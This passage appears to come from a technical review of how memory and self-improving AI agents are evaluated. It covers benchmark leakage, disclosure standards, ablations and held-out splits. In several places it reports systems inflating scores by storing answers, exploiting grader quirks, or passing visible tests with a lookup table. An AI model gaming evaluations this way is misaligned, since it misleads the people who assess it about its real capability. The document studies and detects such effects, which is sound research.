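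Results differed on other kinds of task. On ALFWorld, the agent solved 76.1% of the tasks with Memp and 73.1% with simple retrieval. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it did best without memory. The agent used the same small model on all six benchmarks. That model may write worse notes than a stronger one, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for larger models.

Comparing a memory system with simple retrieval shows only whether the system's notes are more useful than the records it made them from. It doesn't show whether past records help through stored answers or through methods. Raw records contain old answers word for word, so they may help more with near-duplicates than a summary would. Researchers seldom make this comparison. He and colleagues looked at the papers behind the conversational memory systems they tested, along with several other influential papers. Apart from the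 paper on a system designed for retrieval, they found only three that reported results for simple retrieval.

### Answers from training and from the web

Benchmark answers can also reach a model without notes. The model may have seen them during training and stored them in its weights, or it may find them online during the test if it has web access. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls the first internal leakage and the second external leakage.

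A test for external leakage covered five search agents. A program flagged requests to benchmark-related sites, and a language model checked whether the retrieved text closely matched the question. Between 2.1% and 11.2% of the runs leaked, depending on the agent. Blocking the leaks lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 to 5.1 points. For the worst-affected agent, accuracy on the leaked questions fell from 91.6% to 46.5%. That 45.1-point drop on 11.2% of the questions accounts for the agent's overall drop of 5.1 points, as the mixture formula for stored answers would predict.

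Frequent leakage doesn't necessarily raise scores much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six medical benchmarks. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions. But it scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have helped much.

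The researchers' highest estimate of the inflation, about 4 points, is for 149 questions from HLE. It appears to come from comparing the agent's overall score of 24.8% with its score of 20.8% on questions whose search results contained no suspicious links, but those questions may differ in difficulty from the rest. The researchers detected the explicit answer in retrieved pages for only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most 2 points.

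Internal leakage is harder to measure because a correct answer alone doesn't show whether a model memorised the benchmark or knew enough about the subject to work out the answer. Without web access, GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of the questions in BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to require extensive web searches, while smaller open-weight models averaged 1.5%. Pang and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5.5's broader knowledge.

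When the same model takes a test with and without memory, only the version with memory can store verdicts and reference answers from earlier test questions. Notes therefore distort the comparison differently from training data or web access. Both versions have whatever the model learned in training, which may leave less room for improvement but doesn't favour the system with memory in any obvious way. Web access is also equal if both versions have it.

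New questions can't have been in the training data, and blocking websites keeps a model from looking up answers, but neither of these usual precautions stops a system from storing answers on its first pass through a test. MemRL's gain of 21.3 points on HLE is larger than any of the effects of web leaks above, though much of it comes from repeated attempts alone. An agent that finds an answer online may also copy it into its notes, where it remains even if someone blocks the website later.

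### When learning during the test is the point

Many users want a system that gets better at the tasks they give it, including recurring ones. Ouyang and colleagues observe that agents in long-running roles face a continuous stream of tasks and repeat their mistakes if they treat each task as new. At a help desk where a third of the questions have come up before, a stored answer is useful even if it never helps with a different question. A benchmark without repeated questions would underestimate how useful such a memory is.

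Wei and colleagues found some evidence that memory helps more when tasks resemble each other. The similarity of tasks within each dataset correlated with the improvement from ReMem, at 0.72 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A critic could attribute the gains to repetitive benchmark tasks, but the result could also be a reason to use ReMem for repetitive work.

A stream score is therefore a valid measure of learning on that stream, provided it is labeled as such. How well it predicts performance in ordinary use depends on how closely the test resembles that use. The systems tested on DDXPlus received the correct diagnosis after every case, but a doctor may not learn it until weeks later, or ever, so the systems' scores are probably too optimistic for a clinic. Immediate feedback is realistic for a program whose tests run after each change.

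The label matters most when scores from different protocols appear side by side. If a leaderboard lists 57.0% on HLE for a model on its tenth pass and 45% for another model on its first, readers will assume that the higher-scoring model is better at answering difficult questions, when it may only have had more chances to answer the same ones.

### What a report must disclose

Readers can compare two scores only if they know what information each system had and how many chances it had to use it. A report should therefore give:

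- The model, prompts and tools on each side. In the StreamBench runs, Hippocam had its normal tools, while the other systems answered through the benchmark's interface.
- The tasks that supplied the notes, the contents of the memory at the start of the test, and whether the notes changed during it.
- The feedback after each task, with a clear distinction between the system's own judgement, the output of a program, a right-or-wrong verdict and a reference answer.
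- The number of passes and attempts, and which attempt counted.
- The number and order of the tasks, preferably with results for several orders.
- The total computation, including the cost of writing notes, and how much of the memory the system read for each task.
- The score of the same model without memory, and with simple retrieval from the same records.
- For agents with web access, the searches they made and the pages they opened. Wang and colleagues also recommend giving all agents the same closed collection of sources.

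Most of the conditions behind a score can be stated in a sentence or two. For example, a report of Hippocam's StreamBench result could read: "Hippocam scored 81.7% on the first 150 tasks of two streams in a single run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with the reference answer shown after each prediction and computation not matched between systems. The same model without memory or feedback scored 69.0%."

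## Ablations that show what the notes contribute

Even when researchers disclose every condition behind a score, readers can't tell which part of the notes produced it. Researchers can help by running an ablation, in which they remove or change one part of the system, keep everything else the same, and run the test again. But several common ablations remove stored answers and methods together, so they show only the combined effect of the two.

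### Emptying the memory

The simplest ablation keeps the prompt but leaves the notes blank. Suzgun and colleagues used it to separate the effect of Dynamic Cheatsheet's notes from that of its long instructions. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with agents that controlled a body on a simulated island. Thirteen agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours there without an assigned task and recorded what they learned in text files. Every hour the researchers reset the island and cleared the conversation, so only the agents' files carried over. Each agent then had an hour for each of four goals. Thirteen new agents, whose memory files contained only a blank template, attempted the same goals.

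The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, but only two newcomers did. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower.

The notes probably caused these differences, because nothing else distinguished the groups. But some notes described techniques, while others gave exact coordinates that hold only on this island. An empty-memory control removes both kinds of note, so it measures only their total gain. As the mixture formula showed, that gain can come from either answers or procedures, and this control alone can't separate them.

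### Pasting in past outputs

Another ablation skips the note-writing step and puts the past outputs straight into the prompt. Both conditions use the same past outputs, so the comparison shows whether turning them into notes helps.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this on the household tasks of ALFWorld. It compared records of past runs with notes from three systems: ACE, Dynamic Cheatsheet and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which writes reusable sequences of actions. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over four repeats.

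| Model | No notes | Past records | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.6 | 91.1 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.5 | 81.9 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 48.2 |

The records summarised each run separately rather than copying it word for word, so the result is evidence against merging many runs into general lessons, but not against summarising itself.

Records can do better because they show a method in more detail or because they contain solutions to nearly identical tasks. The second explanation is more likely if the advantage appears only on tasks that closely match a record. Using fewer records is another check, because they can cover fewer tasks. With a fixed set of 16 records, GPT-5.4-mini completed 76.8% of the tasks, retaining nearly two-thirds of the full gain. So few records could hardly have contained solutions to most of the 48 test tasks, so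 much of the gain probably came from something more general.

### Swapping in other notes

Notes also make the prompt longer and may change how a model approaches a task, regardless of their content. To test for this, researchers can replace the notes with others of the same length. Replacements from an unrelated field remove both the answers and the methods. Replacements from other tasks of the same kind should preserve any general method but remove answers to particular questions. A large drop in performance with the second kind suggests that the original notes contained stored answers or other task-specific information.

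*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports a swap of the second kind. Its agents work on tasks too long for one prompt, so they save notes to files and continue from those files after the system clears the prompt. The researchers copied each run at the first clearing and continued it with its own notes, with blank notes, or with notes of equal length from another task in the same environment. Averaged over four environments, blank notes lowered the success rate by 14.1 points. Swapped notes lowered it by 11.5 points, so they recovered less than a fifth of the loss from blanking.

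Those notes were valuable mainly for their information about the current task, which is expected when an agent returns to unfinished work. In a test that carries notes from one question to the next, the same pattern would raise the suspicion that the notes store answers. Swapped notes can also mislead the agent, for example by describing progress it hasn't made, and this may account for some of the 11.5 points.

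Tests that replace the notes with unrelated text have given conflicting results. *VibeMemBench* (2026) gave coding agents a few sentences about a woman who cooks dumplings instead of notes on past programming work. The extra text didn't help the three models, which scored 0.7 to 3.4 points lower than they did without notes, though none of the differences was statistically clear. The passage was not matched in length to the real notes.

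By contrast, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, found that the content of ReasoningBank's notes hardly mattered. Agents completed fewer WebArena tasks when the researchers removed the notes, but did about as well with irrelevant sentences or strings of symbols as with the real notes. Comparing the real notes only with an empty memory would have made their content seem useful, even though irrelevant text provided about the same benefit. A third replacement, a damaged version of the real notes, is weaker evidence because, in the printed example, error tags replace only a few words and the advice is still easy to follow.

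The same researchers separately altered the two sources of information in Dynamic Cheatsheet, the retrieved past outputs and the condensed notes. With GPT-4o, changing the past outputs usually lowered the score considerably, while changing the notes often made little difference. On knowledge questions, the two changes had similar effects. In the original Game of 24 results, by contrast, GPT-4o did badly with past outputs alone and very well with curated notes. The two studies may have divided the prompt differently. In the original DC-RS, past outputs reach the generator only through the curator, so changing them also changes the notes.

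*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) compared useful and harmful notes on the same subjects. GPT-5.5 wrote the notes, called skills, in matched pairs before the test, and another model used them on 30 AppWorld tasks. That model solved 23.0% of the tasks without notes, 40.0% with the useful ones and 20.0% with the harmful ones. Because both notes in a pair covered the same subject, the 20-point difference suggests that the advice itself mattered. A model wrote these notes for the experiment, so the result doesn't show that a system would learn such useful notes from its own work.

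### Removing the answers

A more direct test would keep a system's own notes but replace the final answers, and identifiers such as question numbers, names and dataset titles, with placeholders of about the same length. If the notes mainly store answers, the score should fall on questions with an earlier near-duplicate and stay the same on the rest. This test and the variations below are proposals.

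*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) measured something closely related on LongMemEval-V2, a test of long-term memory. The researchers paired single memories with tasks whose answers they contained and with matched tasks whose answers they didn't. The memory helped in 36.0% of pairings when it contained the answer and 6.8% when it didn't. Without the memory, the tasks in the first group were slightly harder, so easier questions can't explain the difference. The researchers also shortened the memories and tracked how often the answer remained, but shortening a text removes other useful content too.

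Removing answers can also damage a method, because a solution may be the example that teaches it. In an experiment on prompt length, Zhang, Lin and colleagues put 400 ARC-AGI training problems in the prompt before asking about other problems. Including the solutions to the training problems raised GPT-5.4's score from 28.2% to 43.4% and GPT-5.5's from 44.2% to 61.0%. The test problems were different, so the models can't simply have copied answers. Someone who removed the solutions and saw GPT-5.4's score fall by 15 points might wrongly conclude that the prompts had stored answers to the test.

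An ablation can also err by removing too little. In the note "7 7 8 11 gives 8 × (7 + 7 − 11)", the answer is the whole expression, so deleting a final "24" would leave it intact. Advice such as "when unsure, choose C" would also remain.

Replacing right answers with plausible wrong ones would give clearer evidence of copying. Suppose a note gives 204 as the answer to an AIME problem, and the researchers change it to 207. If the model then answers 207 to a near-duplicate of that problem, it has almost certainly used the note. Models might ignore a wrong answer they can easily check, so this test works best on questions whose answers are hard to check.

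Identifiers can also appear in the task itself. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave well-known datasets neutral names so that agents couldn't recognise them and apply a solution they already knew. The renaming affects systems both with and without notes, but it prevents old knowledge in either from being mistaken for something learned during the test.

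### Deleting one note

If deleting a note hurts performance only on the tasks that need it, the note probably contributes what it seems to. Cloos and colleagues tested this on the island, which has only twelve cubes, enough for two five-block towers. The rock produces more when it lands hard enough, and one agent had discovered this. The researchers erased every mention of it from that agent's two memory files, then ran the edited and the intact agent five times on each of the four goals.

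After the edit, the agent built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on the other three goals didn't change. Two towers is the most an agent can build without making extra cubes, and a general disruption from the editing should have affected the other goals too. This is strong evidence that the agent relied on the note to make extra cubes.

The note would help with any task that needs more cubes and doesn't describe a particular tower, so it isn't a stored answer. But it relies on a quirk of this simulated world, where throwing a rock creates cubes. Deleting the note showed that it was useful here, but didn't test whether the technique works anywhere else.

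In another agent, the researchers erased the false belief that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its tallest towers then got taller. In a third agent, they erased the discovery that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher. The agent then took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the highest point. But when it was free to climb, it put more objects there than before, apparently because it went back to carrying them. A note can help with one goal and hinder another. The researchers chose these three agents because of their notes, so the results don't show how often a single note matters this much.

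Zhang, Lin and colleagues deleted a note that seemed harmful from their memory for WebShop, the simulated online shop. The memory contained eight workflows in the AWM style, written from 128 perfect shopping runs. The deleted note, Workflow 8, was an instruction to go to the next page of results if nothing matched, and to continue until a suitable item appeared. It didn't specify what counted as suitable or when to stop. The researchers left the other seven workflows, the shopping model and the 50 test sessions unchanged.

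| Shopping model | Notes | Perfect purchases | Average reward | Page turns | Sessions with a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | All eight | 7 of 50 | 0.23 | 421 | 14 |
| | Without workflow 8 | 14 of 50 | 0.37 | 181 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | All eight | 18 of 50 | 0.49 | 559 | 28 |
| | Without workflow 8 | 23 of 50 | 0.59 | 246 | 33 |

Without the advice, both models bought more of the right products, though each condition was run only once. If the sessions are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's 14-point gain runs from about −2 to +30. The change in behaviour is more convincing, because both models turned pages less than half as often.

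Workflow 8 was a general procedure, with placeholders instead of product names, but it was a bad one, so a note's form is a poor guide to its value. The researchers didn't delete any other workflow for comparison, so shortening the memory might have helped regardless of which one they removed. Deleting each of the eight workflows in turn would have tested this.

A deletion that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because the note may be useless or another note may contain the same information. Cloos and colleagues avoided this problem by erasing every mention of a technique instead of a single entry.

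### What repeated rewriting does

The main finding of Zhang, Lin and colleagues is that a model can start with good solutions and spoil them by repeatedly rewriting its notes. A low score with notes therefore doesn't mean that the past work contained nothing useful.

The clearest case used 19 ARC-AGI problems that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes. The model received the correct solution to each problem and updated its notes after every one. By the tenth pass through the set, it solved only 10 of the 19 with the notes. When it wrote notes from all the solutions in a single step, it solved 18. The test used the same problems, so a system that had stored the answers would have done very well. Repeatedly updating the notes had evidently lost the answers without producing a reliable method to replace them.

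The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, because the researchers chose problems that the model had solved, and some of those successes may have been lucky. Ten repeats of the experiment gave averages of 55.8% for notes updated after each problem and 70.0% for notes written in one step. On a broader set of 33 problems, the average still fell substantially, from 58.5% without notes to 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten.

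To find the cause, the researchers limited how GPT-5.4 could change its notes over a stream of 400 updates. Every version received the same solutions in the same order and was tested on new problems from the same families.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add or delete notes, with the old ones visible | 64.0% |
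| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the past solutions and write no notes | 76.6% |

Without any memory, the model scored 38.6%. The table doesn't clearly support Zhang, Lin and colleagues' claim that rewriting notes in place is the most damaging single step. Forbidding it added 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs that allowed rewriting. Hiding the old notes as well added another 20 points. Mistakes in the old notes may have influenced the new ones. Hiding the old notes didn't help when the model processed eight problems at a time, perhaps because mistakes had fewer updates in which to build up.

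### Tracing solved puzzles to the notes

Researchers can also look for the source of each new success without changing the notes. Ho and colleagues did this for ArcMemo, which stores concepts, or ideas separated from the puzzles they came from. In the simpler format, each entry pairs a situation with a suggestion. In the more structured format, entries leave some details open and include cues for when they are relevant. They also list the types of input and output for each operation, so the model can identify which concepts fit together. For each puzzle, a reasoning model looks for relevant cues, then for other concepts that could fill in the open details.

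Ho and colleagues also built their own version of DC-Cu with frozen notes. To make the systems more comparable, they turned off ArcMemo's selection step, so that the generator read every concept. The two systems solved the same number of puzzles, but each solved five that the other didn't. When the researchers searched by hand for notes that could explain these successes, they found related notes for only two of DC-Cu's five puzzles, but for all five of ArcMemo's.

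These percentages represent two of five puzzles and five of five. If the seven traceable successes had been distributed at random among the ten puzzles, all five of ArcMemo's would have been traceable one time in twelve. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a related note may not have caused the success. A large collection of general concepts is likely to contain something relevant to almost any puzzle, including those the system fails. Checking the failed puzzles in the same way would show how often such matches occur by chance.

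Successes traceable to a note don't guarantee a higher score either. On the official measure, the concept memory without selection scored no higher than the model without memory, while the cheatsheet scored 2.5 points more. ArcMemo's gain of about four points appeared only with selection. The three cheatsheet successes without a related note probably came from chance variation between attempts, which can help any system.

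### Changing the order and matching the computation

The order of the tasks can affect the score, which is partly why Ho and colleagues froze the memory in most of their experiments. Reordering can also serve as an ablation, since it keeps the questions the same but changes which notes exist when each one arrives. Wei and colleagues compared easy-first and hard-first streams. A proposed test that could reveal more is to follow pairs of near-duplicates through several random orders. If the notes store answers, whichever question comes second should benefit, and reversing the pair should move the benefit to the other question. If the notes store a method, most questions should improve once the system has found it, with or without a near-duplicate. This test can mislead when a method applies only to a narrow group of questions, since near-duplicates will then be the only ones in the stream that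 need it.

Giving systems with and without notes the same amount of computation tests whether the one with notes does better only because it does more work. Qin and colleagues gave agents a series of machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each. One version of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from earlier problems, while the other started fresh each time. After a quarter of the time, the agents that kept their earlier work led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

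The researchers also compared the agents after they had produced the same number of candidate solutions. On a measure that rewards finding good solutions early, Sonnet 4.6's advantage shrank from 20.9 points to 6.5, and those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol nearly disappeared. The past work had mostly helped the agents reach a first working solution sooner, a benefit that a comparison at equal time includes but one at equal attempts largely excludes. Neither comparison can show whether the agents reused answers or methods, because looking up an answer and running a stored program both save work.

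In another test, on one series of forecasting problems, the agents started afresh each time and received only written summaries of earlier experiments. Three of the four models produced first solutions that were 2.6 to 5.9 points better with summaries from the same series than with summaries from an unrelated one. The final results hardly differed for three models and were worse for the fourth. But the unrelated summaries also concerned machine learning, so they may have contained general advice that helped in both series.

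### Four scores for an invented system

Suppose that a system scores 62% in a single pass over 500 questions with its own notes. Its designers run four ablations with the same model, questions and order:

| Ablation | Score | Reading | What another score would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty memory, same prompt | 45% | The notes add 17 points, from answers, methods or both | Near 62%: the prompt does the work |
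| Unrelated notes of equal length | 47% | Extra text explains about 2 of the 17 points | Near 62%: the content hardly matters |
| Own notes without answers and identifiers | 50% | About 12 points depend on what was removed | Near 62%: the notes hold a method, or a quirk of the grader or dataset |
| No notes, extra attempts with the same computation | 48% | Extra work could explain about 3 points | Near 62%: the notes are no better than more attempts |

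The first three rows divide the 17-point gain into 2 points from any text, 3 from relevant content that remains after answers and identifiers are removed, and 12 that depend on those answers or identifiers. The 3 points in the last row overlap with these, so they shouldn't be added to the total. With 500 questions, the margin of error for a difference between two scores is about 6 points if the runs are treated as independent, so the 12 points are well supported, but the differences of 2 and 3 points could be due to chance.

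Accuracy may have fallen by 12 points, or 60 correct answers, because the notes had stored answers or because the removal ruined useful examples. To find out which, the designers check which questions account for the loss. Ninety of the 500 questions had an earlier near-duplicate, so an even spread would put about 11 of the 60 lost answers among them. The designers find 50 there, so most of the gain came from stored answers.

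## Held-out tasks that separate recall from transfer

An ablation changes the notes and keeps the questions the same. Researchers can also keep the notes the same and test the system on held-out tasks, which weren't used to write or select the notes. If every held-out task has a new answer, the system can't solve any of them by copying an old answer. But held-out tasks can differ from the old ones a little or a lot, and some notes stop working after much smaller changes than others.

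### A ladder of splits

Suppose a system answers questions about a shop's database. One question was "How many orders did customer 118 place in March?", and the answer was 14. The table lists six ways to test the system afterwards, from most to least similar to that question. For each test, it gives an invented example of a note that stops helping at that point.

| Test | Example | Note that stops helping |
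|---|---|---|
| Same task again | The same question, word for word | None, if the note is correct |
| Reworded copy | "In March, how many times did customer 118 order?" | A note that the system finds only by matching the exact wording |
| Same task, new values | Customer 240, in May | "Customer 118 placed 14 orders in March" |
| New task of the same kind | "Which product do customers return most often?" | A saved query that counts one customer's orders in one month |
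| Another benchmark | A hospital's database, with a different grader | "Cancelled orders have the code X" |
| Another domain | Repairing a faulty program | "Look at a table's columns before writing a query" |

Advice such as "check the result in a second way" might help at every step.

Changing the values in a task is the smallest change that separates recall from transfer, because stored answers then fail. Notes can still raise scores on the changed task by storing a template for one form of question, which a new task of the same kind would expose. Notes that exploit grader quirks or dataset artifacts can raise scores on any split within one benchmark, so detecting them requires another benchmark.

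Each step needs its own score without notes, because the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. A note can also stop helping because the model doesn't need it, so the lack of a gain on distant tasks doesn't prove that the notes contain only answers. A gain that disappears as soon as the values change is much stronger evidence that they do.

In an extreme example from SpecBench, a benchmark for coding agents, one program was essentially a lookup table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

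### Keeping the test tasks separate

The notes must stay fixed during the test, because otherwise each held-out task can supply notes for the next. Researchers can freeze copies of the notes after, say, 50, 100 and 200 tasks, and test each copy on the same held-out tasks to see whether transfer grows as the notes accumulate.

Reporting only the best checkpoint would be misleading, because the held-out tasks would have helped select the notes. If the notes do nothing and the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 held-out tasks, the best of five checkpoints will still score about 56% on average. To choose a checkpoint fairly, researchers need a third set of tasks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 this way, with 45 for training, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for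 the final test.

A random split often tests only new values when its designers meant to test new tasks. For example, a task about customer 118 might be in the training set and the same task about customer 240 in the test set. To test new tasks, researchers have to split by family, which means putting all tasks from one template, document or code repository on the same side.

Some held-out tasks may be near-duplicates of the source tasks, which are the tasks the notes are written from, so stored answers can still raise the held-out score. A similarity search can find likely pairs, and comparing their solutions shows which are near-duplicates. Removing the source task from each near-duplicate pair before the system writes any notes keeps the test the same for every system.

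### Retrying failures and solving new tasks

*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* compares the first step of the ladder with more distant steps. Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness. SkillOpt revises a document of instructions and accepts a revision only if it raises the validation score. Evo-Harness collects general advice and procedures for recurring types of task. The four environments were ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping), and corrected versions of τ²-Bench (customer service) and WebArena (simulated websites).

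To make the conditions harsh, the researchers selected tasks for each model that it had failed three times without notes. The systems started with empty notes and updated them only after further failures. Neither the agent nor the model writing the notes received verdicts or correct answers, though SkillOpt used validation scores to accept or reject its revisions.

After each update, the researchers froze the notes and had the system retry once each failed task that the update was based on. Source-task recovery is the share of these retries that succeed. The researchers also tested the notes at several checkpoints on a fixed held-out set, reserved before they chose the source tasks. It contained 134 tasks for ALFWorld, 100 for τ²-Bench, 165 for the four WebArena sites and 80 for WebShop.

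The systems recovered some of their failures in all four environments but rarely made lasting gains on held-out tasks. With ReasoningBank on WebArena, recovery ranged from 3.5% to 15.4%, while most held-out scores ended at or below their starting point. The table gives the held-out scores that Zhao and colleagues highlight. WebShop gives partial credit, so its scores are average rewards out of 100.

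| Model and system | Held-out set | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | WebArena, Reddit (27 tasks) | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | WebArena, Reddit (27 tasks) | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | WebArena, Shopping Admin (46 tasks) | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | WebShop (80 tasks) | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | WebShop (80 tasks) | 27.4 | 27.7 |
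| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | WebShop (80 tasks) | 21.6 | 32.2 |

The second model recovered 11.1% of its source tasks on Reddit but solved two fewer held-out tasks with its notes than without them. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, but held-out scores also levelled off or fell in several cases when the researchers extended the ALFWorld stream to 800 tasks.

The WebArena result is more striking because the held-out tasks may have been quite close to the source tasks. The researchers sampled about a quarter of each site's tasks across its templates, so some held-out tasks probably shared a template with a source task and differed only in their values.

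Some of the recovery may also be luck. The model had failed each source task four times before the retry, three times in the selection and once in the stream. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task will fail it four times in a row 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so many such tasks would pass the selection. The model would then solve 10% of them on the retry even with useless notes, which is well within the range for WebArena. A recovery rate needs a control in which the system retries the same tasks without notes.

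### Correct notes that don't transfer

One reason for the poor transfer was that many notes were wrong. Annotators compared the notes with the failed attempts behind them. For Qwen3.5-27B with ReasoningBank on ALFWorld, 46.5% of the reviewed updates misidentified the cause of the failure, and 41.3% credited steps that had contributed to it. For GPT-5.6 Sol with Evo-Harness, the figures were 31.0% and 21.2%.

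In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. In its note, the agent called the search a success and recommended checking every container of one type before trying another. The note gives a general procedure and no answer, but the procedure is the same search order that wasted most of the agent's time.

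Removing such notes didn't solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues kept only notes they had checked by hand and found correct, then tested them in five configurations. Qwen3.5-27B used ReasoningBank on ALFWorld and τ²-Bench, and GPT-5.6 Sol used Evo-Harness on those two and WebShop. Source-task recovery improved modestly in all five, but in four the final held-out score was no higher than the score without notes. The researchers found that the correct notes still depended on the particular steps and conditions of their source tasks, so a note can be useful for only one task even if it doesn't contain the final answer.

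Notes from successful attempts transferred better. With Qwen3.5-27B, they led to the highest final held-out scores on all four WebArena sites and, when SkillOpt was used, on WebShop. Showing the system the verdicts on its failures, or letting it explore a failed task for another 5, 10 or 20 turns, helped less. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a system can learn what went wrong from its failures, but that successes let it learn what reliably works and how to combine useful actions into a complete procedure.

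However, the comparison also changed the tasks. The successes came from tasks that the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failures from tasks that it had failed in all three. Notes on easier tasks may have been more relevant to the held-out tasks that the model could solve. Comparing notes from one model's successful and failed attempts at the same tasks would separate these explanations. ReasoningBank and SkillOpt normally learn from successes too, so the failure-only results probably understate how well their notes transfer in ordinary use.

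### When a repeated task gets cheaper

Some benchmarks measure learning by how much work a system saves. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent programs on sequences of computer tasks and counted the tokens they used. In one type of sequence, the agent performs the same task three times and then two versions of it with new values, such as a different website or file name. The table gives the average token count for the easy tasks, in thousands.

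| Agent | First run | Second run | Third run | New values | Other new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 198.7 | 78.8 | 63.6 | 96.0 | 139.8 |
| OpenClaw | 1,905.1 | 1,058.5 | 1,118.7 | 868.7 | 897.5 |
| Hermes | 355.9 | 271.4 | 226.7 | 234.1 | 298.6 |
| Claude Code | 252.0 | 94.2 | 99.7 | 171.5 | 104.8 |
| Codex | 128.7 | 116.2 | 115.3 | 107.2 | 157.8 |

GenericAgent used 68% fewer tokens on its third run of the same task than on its first. This doesn't show that it learned a method, because looking up a stored answer would also save tokens, and probably more of them. The tasks with new values took 52% and 30% fewer tokens than the first run, so some of the saving probably came from something more general than a stored answer. But they took more tokens than the third run, which suggests that the rest of the saving was specific to the repeated task.

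Experts reviewed the versions to make sure they were equivalent, but one website may still take more work than another. Running each version with an empty memory would give a firmer baseline. Token counts can also fall because an agent gives up early. Jiang and colleagues report one success rate for the whole sequence, so readers can't check whether the runs that used fewer tokens were as successful as the first.

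Another type of sequence separates recall from transfer more directly by having the agent complete a task, then three unrelated tasks, and then either the original task again or the same task with new values. GenericAgent's median token use fell by 35.2% on the identical task and 29.2% with new values. OpenClaw's fell by 13.1% on the identical task but rose by 22.2% with new values. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to "shortcut memorization", because they found cases in which OpenClaw had memorised the answer to a repeated task.

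The averages in the table don't fit that explanation so well, because OpenClaw used fewer tokens with new values than on its third identical run. A few tasks that used many tokens may have dominated its averages. The results for individual tasks would show whether its stored answers had much effect overall.

### From training tasks to other benchmarks

The same problem arises when a model rewrites its whole harness, the program around it that contains its prompts, tools and memory. The model sees the training tasks and how its attempts scored, so it can write answers into the prompts or the code.

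In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) used such a search to improve a harness on 120 legal tasks. They then tested the harness on 40 held-out tasks from the same benchmark and, further from the original tasks, on three other benchmarks of professional work. RRSI restricts which changes the search can propose and keep. The table also includes the same search without those restrictions and two rival methods, Meta-Harness and TTHE.

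| Harness | Training tasks | Held-out tasks, same benchmark | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Unrestricted search | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

The four improved harnesses scored within a point of each other on the held-out legal tasks, so testing only on those tasks would have made all four methods look equally good. But on the other benchmarks they differed by up to 5.6 points, and TTHE's harness did worse than the original. Training scores would have been even more misleading, because RRSI had the smallest gain on the training tasks and the largest on the other benchmarks.

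Part of any improvement over the original harness may come from using more tokens rather than from better design. The original harness used 1.56 million tokens per attempt, RRSI's used 2.42 million, and the unrestricted search's used 3.80 million.

Wang and colleagues found no transfer on Terminal-Bench. The three models they tested solved an average of 63.2% of held-out tasks both before and after the search. The researchers conclude that the search severely overfitted to its training tasks, but their evidence for this is weaker than these scores suggest. When they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, the average score for a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so there was little improvement that could have failed to transfer. With 34 test tasks and two runs per model, the margin of error for the average change is also about 9 points if the runs are treated as independent,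 so the test could have missed a real improvement of 5 points.

Larger test sets did reveal gains of about that size. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), models rewrote their own harness, starting from a 49-line program. Each of five rounds used 12 training tasks from each of five benchmarks. No training task appeared twice, so storing its answer did not help later. The held-out sets contained 29 to 100 tasks per benchmark.

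| Model | Original | After five rounds | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | +5.3 | +1.4 to +9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (average of three runs) | 55.7 | 60.6 | +5.0 | +1.5 to +8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | +1.9 | −2.0 to +6.0 |
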